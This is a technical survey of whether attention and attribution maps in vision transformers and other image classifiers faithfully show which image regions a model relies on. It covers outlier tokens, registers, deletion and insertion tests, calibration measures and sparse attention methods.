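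Baxevanakis and colleagues confirmed most of this for DINOv2-G but found exceptions in other models. High-norm tokens also occur in smaller networks such as OpenCLIP-B, so model size alone doesn't predict them. In DINOv2-L, some patches drew extreme attention without having a high norm, so checking norms can miss them. The pattern also changed in networks that progressively merge patches. In one of these, PVT-b2, high-norm tokens were worse than ordinary ones at predicting the class (63.54% against 69.29%).

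*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) showed that a small set of neurons determines where the bright spots appear. In OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, the outliers formed in the MLP of layer 6, where fewer than ten neurons were consistently very active at those positions. For a small set of such neurons, the researchers copied each neuron's highest activation to a chosen patch and set its activation to zero everywhere else. The high norm and the class token's attention both moved to that patch. The researchers could also arrange the outliers in the shape of a heart. Editing random neurons had little effect.

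They then moved the outliers to an extra token outside the image. The attention maps lost their stray bright spots, and accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 71.3%. Switching the neurons off without moving the outliers lowered accuracy by about 20%. The network therefore needs the stored information, but not on any particular patch. This is strong evidence, at least for the networks they tested, that the position of such a bright spot does not show which part of the image the network used.

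Jiang and colleagues also moved the outliers onto misleading words written in a picture. The words then caused fewer errors, because outlier tokens lose the content of their own patch. The brightest patch in a map can therefore be one whose content the network has discarded.

*Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (Varma, Rufail and colleagues, 2026) seems to find that outliers matter little, but it is weak evidence against the results from networks with clear outliers. The paper used sparse autoencoders, which break a token's vector into a small number of active features. Removing the five most active features from outlier tokens changed the later patch representations by 0.31%, compared with 48.17% for registers, the dedicated storage tokens that Darcet and colleagues introduced. However, the paper studied DINOv2-Small, in which neither Darcet and colleagues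 nor Baxevanakis and colleagues found true outliers. It counted the 2.37% of tokens with the largest norms as outliers, a rule that selects tokens whether or not they form a distinct group. Removing the five least active register features had nearly the same effect as removing the five most active (47.05%), so the experiment gives little evidence about which register features mattered.

### How outliers lower the mean importance score

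The brightest patch sets the scale of a rescaled map, so outliers darken the rest. Suppose four background tokens in a 196-patch map have attention weights of 0.10 each, twenty patches on the puffin have 0.02 each, and the other 172 share the remaining 0.20 equally. After rescaling, the puffin's patches score only 0.19 each, and the mean importance score is 0.04. If the four background tokens drop to the level of the other 172, the puffin's patches rise to 1 and the mean rises to 0.10. The Sparsity ratio falls from about 25 to 10, although the map now shows the bird clearly.

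Darcet and colleagues made a similar change by training networks with registers, extra learned tokens that belong to no patch and that the network discards at the end. They used four registers, though one was enough to remove the visible bright spots. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 84.3% to 84.8% for DINOv2 and stayed at 84.7% for DeiT-III. On one collection, the score of a method that finds objects from the network's features rose from 35.3 to 55.4 with DINOv2 but fell from 38.8 to 37.1 with OpenCLIP.

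By the arithmetic above, adding registers could make a network look less focused while making its maps easier to read. Anyone who chose between the two versions by mean importance score might choose the one without registers, whose maps have misleading bright spots. Leaving registers out of the map is correct because they don't correspond to any part of the image, but the share of attention they receive should be reported beside the score. If 60% of the class token's attention goes to registers, a map of the patches describes only the other 40%.

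### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token that draws a large share of attention from many others, largely regardless of what its patch shows. When a head has nothing useful to collect, it still can't give every token zero weight, because softmax weights sum to 1. But it can add almost nothing by putting most of its weight on a token with a very small value vector. A sink can also hold useful information, as the outlier tokens in DINOv2 do, and attention weights alone can't distinguish the two cases.

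Xu and colleagues tried to speed up networks by skipping tokens that received little attention. They chose layers by counting the tokens whose average attention was below a tenth of the maximum, a count that one strong attention sink can raise by itself. Skipping the low-attention tokens reduced performance until the researchers retrained the network to imitate its original outputs. After retraining, they achieved speedups of up to 80% with little loss. Concentrated attention showed where the retrained network could skip computation, but the original network still depended on some of the low-attention tokens.

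### Spotlights in brain scans

Sparse attention can arise before a network has mixed any information between patches. In *Vision transformer autoencoders captures local and non-local features in brain imaging*, Islam, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer to compress each brain MRI scan into 128 numbers and rebuild the scan from them. From the first attention layer onwards, less than a fifth of the patches received attention from all the others.

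Islam and colleagues traced the pattern to the learned matrix that turns patches into tokens. It mapped most patches to tokens pointing in nearly the same direction, with an average correlation of 0.81 between them. The researchers call these "audience tokens". The rest, which they call "spotlight tokens", had a correlation of only 0.30 with the audience tokens and with one another. Across 500 scans, spotlight tokens made up 18% of the brain patches on average. When the researchers retrained the network from a different random start, the spotlight tokens appeared in much the same places, with correlations above 0.92 between the maps of their positions.

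Many spotlights lay along deep folds, around the fluid-filled ventricles, or in the cerebellum and brainstem. Islam and colleagues interpret this as the network focusing on informative anatomy. That is plausible, because these areas vary between people and their patches contain sharp boundaries. The spotlights' stable positions are weaker evidence, because the scans were aligned beforehand, so the same structures appear in roughly the same patches for everyone. A matrix that gives unusual patches unusual tokens would produce this pattern whether or not the later layers made much use of those tokens.

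The network's design is another reason not to assume that the high-attention patches are the regions it used. It compresses a scan into 128 numbers by averaging all its final tokens, so the 82% of patches that receive little attention also contribute directly to the result. Testing whether the network relied more on the high-attention patches would require blanking them out, separately blanking out an equal number of low-attention patches, and comparing how much the 128 numbers changed in each case. Islam and colleagues instead changed the 128 numbers and looked at which parts of the rebuilt scan changed. This shows what the numbers represent, and some of them represented structures across the whole brain.

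### The dispute over attention as explanation

The argument about whether attention weights explain a decision began in research on language models. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace tested text classifiers that assigned a weight to each word and based their decision on the weighted sum. They compared the weights with two other measures of importance, gradients and the change in output after removing each word, and often found weak agreement. They then shuffled the weights among the words, which in many cases hardly changed the output. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that still gave almost the same prediction, and often found very different ones. They argued that if very different weights lead to the same decision, the original weights can't be the reason for it.

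In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set some attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest and checked whether the classifier changed its decision. Removing the highest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one, so the weights carried some information about importance. But the decision often stayed the same without the highest weight, and removing weights in order of their gradients generally changed it sooner than removing them in order of size. Concentrated weights could therefore give the wrong impression of how many words the decision needed.

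In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected mainly that Jain and Wallace had picked alternative weights separately for each text while leaving the rest of the classifier unchanged. In a trained network, one set of parameters has to produce the weights for every text, so they can't be chosen independently. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained complete networks to match the original predictions with different attention, which was possible to some extent but harder than the earlier results had suggested. They also found that for some datasets a classifier with equal weights on all words did about as well as one with learned attention, which makes those datasets unsuitable for testing attention.

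In another test, Wiegreffe and Pinter transferred attention weights to a simpler network that processed each word without its context. The original weights helped this network more than weights it learned for itself, but the deliberately altered ones didn't, so the original weights had captured something real about which words mattered for the task. They also argued that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false.

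That last point is fair if an explanation only has to offer one reasonable account of a decision, but it doesn't support a claim about reliance. If two sets of weights give the same prediction and highlight different words, neither set alone shows that the other words were unnecessary. The text classifiers were also an easier case than a vision transformer, because their attention fed almost directly into the decision. A vision transformer's last-layer map of a puffin comes after many rounds of mixing, so evidence that attention was partly informative in those classifiers doesn't automatically apply to it.

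### Filtering attention or intervening on activations

One recent approach, from Ayyar and colleagues, still uses attention but tries to filter it. They apply rollout to each head separately, then compute the mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of each resulting table. They set entries of at least *μ* + *Kσ* to 1 and all others to 0, where *K* is a chosen constant. To make the final map, they add up the filtered tables, weighting each by its highest value before filtering.

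On the photographs of Mexican buildings, filtering improved the deletion score from 0.345 to 0.323 and the insertion score from 0.848 to 0.867. Adding gradients for the chosen class further improved deletion to 0.282 and insertion to 0.878. These gains are small compared with the variation between images, where the deletion score had a standard deviation of about 0.15 to 0.18.

The filtered maps are sparse largely because of the filter itself. In any list of numbers, at most 1/(1 + *K*²) can lie *K* or more standard deviations above the mean, so with *K* = 2 at least 80% of each head's table becomes zero. A low mean importance score after this step therefore partly reflects the choice of *K*. The filter also relies on rare, strong attention marking important regions. In a network with high-norm background tokens, it could keep the stray bright spots and remove the weaker attention to the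 bird.

Izadi and colleagues abandon attention weights and intervene on the network's activations, the vectors it computes on the way to its output. To score the puffin's beak, their method, CAAP, works as follows:

1. It runs the network on the photograph and on a blank white image, and stores the activations from both runs.
2. In the blank run, it replaces the activations at the beak patch and its eight neighbours with those from the photograph, from the first layer to about two thirds of the way through the network.
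3. It lets the class token continue to the output and records the "puffin" score.

Repeating this for every patch gives a map in which each score measures that patch's effect on the output. On CLIP-L/14, CAAP had a deletion score of 34.35, against 44.27 for the next best method (lower is better). But on DeiT3-L/16, a gradient method called Libra IxG+ beat it with a larger gap between insertion and deletion scores, and on DINOv2 two other methods placed their highest score on the object more often.

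The block of nine patches also limits how sharp a map can be. If only one token carried useful information, all nine blocks that contain it could score highly, giving high scores to about 5% of a 14 by 14 grid. Izadi and colleagues found that inserting a single patch worked worst, probably because one token in a blank image gives the network too little information. The network also never receives a mixture of photograph and blank activations in normal use, though they report that transformers seem to tolerate it.

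A high CAAP score is better evidence than a high attention weight because it shows that the inserted activations can raise the class score. But those activations already contain information from other patches. Izadi and colleagues count this as an advantage because it preserves a patch's interactions with other patches, but it also makes the score weaker evidence that the network relied on a particular region. If the rock's activations raise the "puffin" score, the reason may be the rock itself or information about the bird that those activations contain. Telling these apart requires changing the pixels of the photograph.

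## Whether the output depends on the highlighted patches

Researchers can measure concentration from the map alone, but to measure reliance they have to change the photograph and run the classifier again. In the most common tests, they hide or reveal patches in order of importance and record how the class score changes. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko proposed two of these tests in 2018, the deletion score and the insertion score, and Ayyar and colleagues describe both as widely adopted benchmarks.

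### Deletion and insertion scores

Gomez and colleagues compute the deletion score as follows:

1. Sort the patches from the highest importance score to the lowest.
2. Black out the first patch, run the classifier, and record the score of the class it originally predicted.
3. Black out the next patch as well, and continue until the whole image is black.
4. Divide the recorded class scores by the largest of them, plot them against the share of the image hidden, and take the area under the curve.

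A low area is good, because hiding the patches that matter should make the class score fall quickly. The insertion score starts from a blurred copy of the photograph and sharpens the patches in the same order. A high area is good here, because the class score should recover quickly.

For example, suppose a photograph has four patches with importance scores of 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0. As the patches disappear one by one, the "puffin" score drops from 1 to 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The area under the straight lines joining these points gives a deletion score of 0.325.

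This calculation uses only the order of the importance scores. Raising them to the fourth power gives 1, 0.41, 0.06 and 0, which cuts the mean importance score from 0.58 to 0.37. The map looks more focused, but the deletion and insertion scores don't change because the ranking and the classifier are the same.

The mean, by contrast, depends on the values but not on which patch has which value. Swapping the 1 and the 0 leaves the mean at 0.58, but the deletion test then starts with one of the patches that matter least. If removing each patch still lowers the class score by the same amount as before, the deletion score rises to 0.625. So neither the mean nor the deletion score can be calculated from the other.

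Very sparse maps cause a practical problem for both tests. If 12 of the puffin's 196 patches score 1 and the rest score 0, the map doesn't rank the other 184 against each other, so the result partly depends on how the software breaks ties.

### The bird benchmark, column by column

Gomez and colleagues ran both tests on the eleven maps in their bird benchmark. The rows below go from the highest Sparsity ratio to the lowest. The last two columns measure calibration, which is a separate property.

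| Source of the map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion correlation | Insertion correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BR-NPA | 0.016 | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.02 |
| ProtoTree | 0.212 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| B-CNN | 0.021 | 0.30 | 0.27 | −0.02 |
| Ablation-CAM on ResNet50 | 0.022 | 0.26 | 0.36 | −0.04 |
| Grad-CAM++ on ResNet50 | 0.016 | 0.21 | 0.35 | −0.07 |
| RISE on ResNet50 | 0.028 | 0.18 | 0.57 | −0.11 |
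| IBP | 0.081 | 0.48 | 0.23 | −0.04 |
| Score-CAM on ResNet50 | 0.021 | 0.27 | 0.32 | −0.05 |
| Grad-CAM on ResNet50 | 0.029 | 0.16 | 0.35 | −0.12 |
| "AM" on ResNet50 | 0.036 | 0.22 | 0.31 | −0.09 |
| ProtoPNet | 0.296 | 0.37 | 0.10 | −0.06 |

ProtoTree has the second sparsest maps but a deletion score of 0.212, while every map of the plain ResNet50 scores 0.036 or less. Hiding the regions that ProtoTree's map ranks highest leaves much of its class score in place. Yet its insertion score is the third best in the table. One explanation is that the highlighted regions help but the network can also use other evidence, which would fit the fact that Gomez and colleagues scored only the first of ProtoTree's several maps. ProtoTree is also a different network from ResNet50 and may react differently to black squares, so the gap in deletion scores isn't purely a difference between maps.

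Sparser maps did somewhat better on deletion overall. The rank correlation between a high Sparsity ratio and a low deletion score is 0.49 across all eleven maps and 0.71 across the six for ResNet50. For insertion, the correlation across those six is only 0.20. Six maps are too few to establish a pattern, and other experiments suggest the opposite.

*Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) compared two kinds of map for a network that recognises hand signs. The Grad-CAM++ maps fitted tightly around the fingers, while the Grad-CAM maps covered the whole hand and a little beyond. Grad-CAM did better on every measure of faithfulness. When the researchers multiplied each image by its Grad-CAM++ map, which darkens the areas with low scores, the class score fell by 97.4% on average. They conclude that the sharper maps leave out context that the network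 uses. The 97.4% drop is weak evidence for this by itself, because a sparser map darkens more of the image whether or not it is accurate, but Grad-CAM's better deletion and insertion scores don't have that problem.

### Calibration, or bringing the values back in

Gomez and colleagues call a map perfectly calibrated if each patch's importance score is proportional to its effect on the class score. To test this, they hide patches as in the deletion test and record how far the class score falls at each step. The deletion correlation is the linear correlation between these drops and the importance scores. The insertion correlation uses the rises in the class score as patches become sharp.

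In the four-patch example, the drops are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. Their correlation with the original importance scores is 0.86, and with the fourth powers it is 0.99. The correlation can therefore distinguish two maps that have the same deletion score, and here it is higher for the sharper map. With more even drops, it would be higher for the flatter one. This measure is less strict than the definition of calibration, because adding a constant to every importance score changes the scores' proportions but not the correlation.

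On the bird photographs, the deletion correlations run from 0.10 to 0.57, but the insertion correlations are all between −0.12 and 0.04. By the insertion test, the values in these maps reflect the patches' effects about as well as random numbers would. Gomez and colleagues point out that the methods were not designed to be calibrated. Interactions between patches may also contribute. The first few sharp patches may not be enough to identify a bird, so the largest rise may come later, when a patch with a middling score completes the outline.

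Calibration also varies with the task. RISE had the highest deletion correlation on the birds, at 0.57, but in the embryo study by Gomez and colleagues it had the lowest of nine approaches, at −0.22.

*Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment* (Walker, Simon and colleagues, 2024) introduces Magnitude Aligned Scoring, a measure that uses both the order of the patches' scores and their values. It compares two curves at each step of an insertion test. The model response is the class score so far, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The density response is the top-*k* share, the fraction of the map's total score held by the *k* patches revealed so far.

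The gap between the curves is a penalty subtracted from the insertion score. In the deletion version, the density response runs from 1 down to 0, and the penalty is added because a lower deletion score is better.

Walker and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a warplane and two attribution maps, one of them noisy. The noisy map had the higher ordinary insertion score, 0.992 against 0.975, but it also had the larger penalty, 0.183 against 0.067. Subtracting the penalty left it with the lower final score, 0.809 against 0.908. Adding a constant to every score in a map changed the new measure but not the older insertion and deletion measures.

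Magnitude Aligned Scoring and the deletion correlation can rank a map and its sharpened version differently. In the four-patch example, the penalty is about 0.05 for the original map and 0.11 for the fourth powers, so the deletion version of the score rates the original as better (0.37 against 0.43, before any final rescaling). The correlation rates the fourth powers as better because it allows for a constant offset, whereas the penalty depends on each patch's share of the total. Walker and colleagues tested their measure partly by whether it penalised noise, which assumes that a clean map is a better one. That is not always true of a classifier that uses scattered evidence.

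### Two dogs in one picture

If a photograph shows two dogs and the map highlights only one, hiding that dog may not change the output, because the other dog is enough for the label "dog". In that case, the output does not depend on the highlighted patches, even though the map is concentrated and those patches are evidence for the label.

The tests treat this case differently. In a picture of 16 patches, two dogs fill one patch each. The class score is 1 if at least one dog is visible and 0 otherwise. One map gives an importance score of 1 to only one dog's patch, and another gives 1 to both dogs' patches. In each map, all other patches score 0 and are in random order.

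| Measure | One dog marked | Both dogs marked |
|---|---|---|
| Mean importance score | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.53 on average | 0.09 |
| Insertion score (higher is better) | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Judged by its mean, the incomplete map looks twice as focused. Insertion can't distinguish the two maps because one dog is enough to restore the label. Only deletion reveals the missing dog. The incomplete map even scores slightly better on the insertion version of Magnitude Aligned Scoring (0.97 against 0.94), because the class score has already reached 1 when half of the two-dog map's total importance is still to be inserted.

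Redundancy of this kind is common in real photographs. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) divides each picture into a 7 by 7 grid and looks for minimal sufficient explanations, small sets of patches that are enough by themselves for a confident prediction. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports such a search on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, counting a set as sufficient if it kept at least 90% of the classifier's original confidence. About 80% of the photographs had a sufficient set covering no more than a fifth of the picture, which is good evidence that a few regions are often enough. But about 30% had more than one such set, even when the sets could share at most one patch. For those photographs, a sparse map of one set would correctly show patches that are enough for the prediction but wrongly suggest that all of them are necessary.

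A region that is enough to produce a label when the rest of the image is hidden may stop being enough when some of the surroundings are restored. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) gives an example in which a small part of a photograph is enough for the label "ladybug", but revealing 20 more pixels of the original changes the label to a young newt.

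Evidence can also be spread so widely that no compact region is necessary. *AgroVisNet* (2026) tested two kinds of map for a network that identifies plant diseases from leaves. Removing pixels in the maps' order gave deletion scores of 0.356 and 0.340, worse than the 0.225 for removing pixels at random. The paper's explanation is that the leaf fills most of the frame, so most of the diseased texture remains after a compact region is removed. Random removal also scatters damage across the whole leaf, which may disrupt texture more than one large hole does. On insertion, both maps beat the random order (0.932 and 0.925 against 0.902). These results suggest that the highlighted region was useful to the network, but not that it was necessary.

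### Photographs with holes in them

Deletion and insertion scores are interpreted on the assumption that the class score changes because evidence is removed or restored. It could also change because the classifier was not trained on photographs with black squares. Gomez and colleagues checked this by comparing a ResNet50's internal representations of 100 photographs during the tests with those of 500 unaltered ones. With 40% of the image hidden, the representations were already far from those of unaltered photographs. Blurring changed them less, probably because a blurred photograph keeps its broad shapes and colours.

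*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) tested over 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50 and varied what replaced the hidden pixels, including fixed colours, noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods on deletion changed substantially with the replacement. The insertion ranking was steadier because about 80% of the insertion score came from steps where the images were still far from the training data. Maps therefore scored well on insertion mostly by quickly making the picture look normal again.

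Picard and colleagues show that the choice of replacement matters even for a linear model with score Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ + *b*, where *x*ᵢ is a pixel's brightness and *w*ᵢ its weight. Setting a pixel to zero changes the score by *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ. Adding noise *ξ* to it changes the score by *w*ᵢ*ξ*, which doesn't depend on the pixel's brightness. Setting a bright pixel (0.9) with a weight of 1 to zero therefore changes the score by 0.9, while doing the same to a dim pixel (0.2) with a weight of 2 changes it by only 0.4. But the same amount of noise has twice the effect on the score when added to the dim pixel. Picard and colleagues prove that different attribution methods are optimal for the two replacements, even though the model is fully known. A test of whether the output depends on a pixel therefore needs to specify the replacement.

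How patches are removed can even determine whether a test distinguishes attribution maps from a random order. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) studied a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. When they masked patches in black, six class-specific attribution maps had deletion scores between 0.346 and 0.358, and a random order scored 0.355. When they instead blocked patches inside the attention calculation, so that nothing unfamiliar took their place, the random order scored 0.512, while Grad-CAM and a gradient-based version of attention rollout both scored 0.336.

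Ordinary last-layer attention scored 0.407 in this second test, clearly better than random. This is some evidence for attention maps, although the network was right on only 57% of the scans. Part of Grad-CAM's lead came from computing its maps for a specific class. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged the maps over the classes, Grad-CAM's deletion score worsened to 0.475, which is worse than last-layer attention's.

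It also helps to run the deletion test in both directions, because any damage that masking does regardless of order affects both runs. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) removes a transformer's 196 patches one by one, first from most to least important and then in reverse, and subtracts the area under the first curve from the area under the second. On ImageNet, attention rollout scored about 0.27 (the areas round to 0.47 and 0.21), and the paper's own method scored 0.38.

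*Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026) uses a similar difference for mammograms and fills the gaps with values interpolated from neighbouring pixels. It also measures reliance without a map by filling in the lesion from the surrounding tissue, recording the drop in the classifier's score, and subtracting the average drop for up to five regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. For the puffin, this would mean painting over the beak and then, as a control, painting over other areas of the same shape. The method requires choosing the region in advance, but it measures reliance more directly than any score for a whole map.

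### Seven tests on embryo images

Even tests that all claim to measure faithfulness can rank maps in nearly opposite orders. In their embryo study, Gomez and colleagues compared five post-hoc methods, which explain a network after training, with four attention models, which produce their own maps. They applied seven measures to 100 images. Four were the deletion and insertion scores and the two correlations. The other three multiply the image by the map or by its inverse, so they depend on the map's values as well as its order:

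- Average drop is the relative fall in the class score when the image is multiplied by the map, and low is good.
- Increase in confidence is the share of images for which the same multiplication raises the class score, and high is good.
- Average drop in deletion is the relative fall when the image is multiplied by one minus the map, which darkens the important areas. High is good.

Agreement between the measures was mostly low, and they fell into two groups: a masking group (the deletion score, the deletion correlation and average drop in deletion) and a highlighting group (the other four). The table gives the average rank of each of the nine approaches.

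| Source of the map | Type | Masking tests | Highlighting tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| BR-NPA | Attention model | 1.67 | 8.0 |
| IBP | Attention model | 2.33 | 8.5 |
| B-CNN | Attention model | 4.33 | 5.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | Post-hoc | 4.33 | 3.0 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Post-hoc | 5.67 | 3.25 |
| Score-CAM | Post-hoc | 5.67 | 2.75 |
| ABN | Attention model | 6.67 | 5.5 |
| RISE | Post-hoc | 6.67 | 3.75 |
| "AM" | Post-hoc | 7.67 | 4.75 |

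Attention models do better on the masking tests, and post-hoc methods do better on the highlighting tests, though ABN is an exception among the attention models. All the networks had accuracies of about 70% to 71%, so accuracy doesn't explain the split. Other differences between the networks might explain it, because the five post-hoc methods all explain the same network, while each attention model is a separate network.

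BR-NPA's results suggest this too. Its class score fell by 91% when the image was multiplied by the map and by 89% when it was multiplied by the inverse. For Score-CAM on the ordinary network, the falls were only 11% and 36%. The BR-NPA network may need both the highlighted area and its surroundings, in which case the highlighted area is necessary but not sufficient. Or any darkening may lower its score. Darkening a random area of the same size would help to distinguish these explanations.

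A more basic difficulty, according to Gomez and colleagues, is that the effect of hiding one area depends on which others are already hidden. In the extreme case of the two dogs, hiding the first has no effect and hiding the second then removes the whole class score, so neither dog has a single "true" importance.

### Removing the evidence and training again

Retraining the model on altered data avoids the problem of unfamiliar images. Hooker and colleagues introduced this approach in 2019 as ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They removed the pixels rated important from every image in the dataset, trained a new network, and checked whether its accuracy fell further than after random removal.

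Redundancy can also make this test misleading. In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) give the example of a film review that calls the movie "great" and adds that the writer "really liked it". If an importance measure correctly picks out "great" and that word is removed, a retrained model can learn the sentiment from "liked", so its accuracy barely falls. Their recursive version of the test therefore recomputes the importance scores after each round of removal and retraining, so that "liked" can become important once "great" is gone. They removed a tenth of the words per round and summarised the result as a percentage, where removing words in random order scores 0 and a higher score means the measure is more faithful.

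In the experiment, the sparsest of the four importance measures could be the most faithful or worse than random, depending on the dataset. Attention in a recurrent text classifier was the sparsest on some datasets, especially bAbI, a set of artificial reading tasks. On the second and third of these tasks, it was also the most faithful, at 75% and 78%. On the other datasets, the sparsest measure was usually integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one. Its faithfulness there ranged from 38% for one collection of film reviews to −14% for a task about whether one sentence follows from another.

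Madsen and colleagues describe attention in their main text as significantly sparser than the other measures, and recommend sparse explanations as easier to understand. But in their appendix, they suggest that the differences are probably too small to matter in practice. Their firmer finding is that faithfulness depends on both the model and the task.

*EvalAttAI* (2023) points out that a test with retraining no longer uses the model that the map was meant to explain. If researchers removed every puffin's beak and trained a new classifier, it might learn to use the feet. The new classifier's high accuracy would show that the feet contain enough information, but not that the original classifier used them. Madsen and colleagues accept that their method evaluates a type of model rather than a particular trained one. They also found that removing words can reveal the correct label. If "bad" is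 removed only from negative reviews, any review that still contains it must be positive.

### Networks with random weights

A map can fail tests that don't involve hiding patches. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's parameters with random ones in stages and checked whether the maps changed. They also trained networks on random labels, so the networks could learn nothing about the classes. According to Picard and colleagues, these tests exposed methods whose maps depended only on the input image.

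Later work has extended these checks and made them a routine control. In the sign-language study, the maps were no longer sharply localised after the network was randomised. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* adds a map, made without a classifier, that marks small spots standing out from their surroundings. If this map gives the same result as an attribution map, the image alone may explain that result.

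*Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* describes sensitivity to randomising the weights as a basic check, and notes that Grad-CAM passes it. Passing shows only that the map depends on the weights in some way. A map that marks one of two dogs could change completely when the weights are randomised and still misidentify which patches the trained network needs for its output.

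### Similar predictions, different maps

A classifier that behaves well may not have a map that shows even roughly the right evidence. *Non-identifiability of Explanations* tested a related idea with networks that predict how authentic people find AI-generated images. Re Depaolini and Hasson took six pretrained networks, left their weights fixed, and trained a small prediction layer on top of each. They repeated the training ten times with different random starts and data splits.

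Within each network, Grad-CAM maps from the ten runs were similar, with average correlations of 0.78 to 0.99, but all ten runs shared the same fixed features, so some similarity was to be expected. Between networks, the correlations were low to moderate for Grad-CAM and near zero for maps made by masking, apart from 0.35 between two closely related networks, VGG16 and VGG19. Even networks that performed about equally well could produce different maps. Barlow Twins and DenseNet161, two of the best, had almost the same correlation with human ratings (0.62 and 0.63), but their maps agreed only partly.

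Some of the networks also used different information. The two VGG networks had learned to predict authenticity mainly from image quality. People's ratings of authenticity and quality were closely correlated (0.84). With quality controlled for, the VGG networks' predictions had almost no correlation with authenticity (0.01 and 0.03), compared with 0.24 for Barlow Twins.

Re Depaolini and Hasson conclude that such maps are weak evidence about how people judge authenticity, but each map could still be a faithful account of its own network. If two networks' maps differ, the networks could rely on different regions, or they could rely on the same regions and at least one map is misleading. Neither the networks' predictions on whole images nor the concentration of their maps can settle which is true. A better test would be to hide the same regions from both networks and compare the effects.

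## Models trained or pruned to be sparse

A sparse map of an ordinary network is weak evidence that the network relies on few regions. Some researchers have therefore tried to build sparsity into the network, hoping that dark areas of the map will then mark regions the network did not use. Whether this works depends on what the method makes sparse.

| Method | What becomes sparse | What can stay dense |
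|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | The weights in an attention layer | The mixture of patches inside each token |
| Penalty on evidence maps | The evidence each location adds to a class score | The area of the image behind each location |
| Adversarial training | The weights of a linear model, and often the attribution maps of a deep network | Reliance on strong features, if there are many |
| Pruning | The network's parameters | The set of pixels those parameters process |
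| Tunable attribution | The finished map | The network's use of the image |

### Attention weights of exactly zero

Softmax gives every token some weight. Sparsemax, from Martins and Astudillo, instead picks the list of weights *p* that is closest to the raw scores *z*, among all lists that contain no negative numbers and sum to 1:

sparsemax(*z*) = argmin ‖*p* − *z*‖²

Sparsemax subtracts a threshold *τ* from every raw score and replaces negative results with zero, with *τ* chosen so that the weights sum to 1. For raw scores of 1.0, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, *τ* is 0.4, so the weights are 0.6, 0.4, 0 and 0. Softmax would give 0.37, 0.30, 0.18 and 0.15.

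The mean importance score barely reflects this change, falling from 0.46 to 0.42 while the effective number of patches falls from 3.8 to 2.0.

Sparsemax allows zero weights but doesn't force them, since four tokens with equal raw scores still get 0.25 each. If one raw score is at least 1 higher than all the others, its token gets all the weight. A token with zero weight gets no training signal through its weight on that example, because a small change in its raw score doesn't change any of the weights. A network that starts out giving the puffin's beak zero weight could therefore be slow to learn to use it.

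Sparsegen adds a setting *λ*, always below 1, that controls the degree of sparsity:

sparsegen(*z*) = argmin ‖*p* − *z*‖² − *λ*‖*p*‖²

Expanding the squares shows that this equals sparsemax applied to *z*/(1 − *λ*). With *λ* = 0.5, the raw scores in the example double and the weights become 0.7, 0.3, 0 and 0. With *λ* = 0.8, the first token gets all the weight. With *λ* = −1, all four tokens get some weight. But because *λ* only rescales the raw scores, a network can cancel its effect by learning raw scores that are smaller or larger by the same factor.

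### How a network can get around a penalty

Suppose we trained a vision transformer with a penalty on the mean importance score of its attention map. The network could lower the penalty without changing what it uses. It could raise a token's attention weight and shrink its value vector to match, which would leave the token's contribution the same.

For example, suppose 20 of 196 patches have an attention weight of 0.05 each and the rest have none. The mean importance score is 0.10. If one of the 20 weights rises to 0.525 and the other nineteen halve to 0.025, the mean importance score falls to 0.01. But every patch still contributes exactly what it did before if the network also divides the value vector of the patch with the raised weight by 10.5 and doubles those of the other nineteen. A network could learn to do this because value vectors depend on each patch's content and position.

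An entropy penalty would also fall in this example, though less sharply. Exact zeros would rule out this particular method, because a token with zero weight contributes nothing, whatever its value vector. But earlier layers could still combine the relevant information from all 20 patches into one token, and the last layer could then give that token all its attention. The map would have one bright patch, although the output would still depend on all 20.

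An experiment by Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, suggests that networks can rearrange information in this way. Like Wiegreffe and Pinter, the researchers pushed the attention of text classifiers as far as possible from its original pattern. On IMDb film reviews, the accuracy of a recurrent network (one that reads a text word by word) fell from 90% to 76% when they changed only the attention. When they trained a new network with the same aim, its attention was just as far from the original, but accuracy stayed at 90%. The new network had probably stored the same information at different positions.

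### Sparse attention in text classifiers

Meister and colleagues mainly ask whether sparse attention identifies a small set of influential words. They trained a recurrent network and a small transformer on each of three collections of English texts: IMDb and SST for judging sentiment, and 20News for identifying topics. Both networks turn the words into vectors that also carry context, then use attention to combine those vectors into one.

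To measure how much each vector mixes information, they used gradients to calculate how strongly each word influenced it. They then took the normalised entropy of those influences, which is 1 when all words influence the vector equally. They also used gradients to calculate each word's importance to the final output, and computed the rank correlation between this importance and the attention weights.

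| Network and texts | Entropy, softmax | Entropy, sparsemax | Correlation, softmax | Correlation, sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, IMDb | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Recurrent, 20News | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
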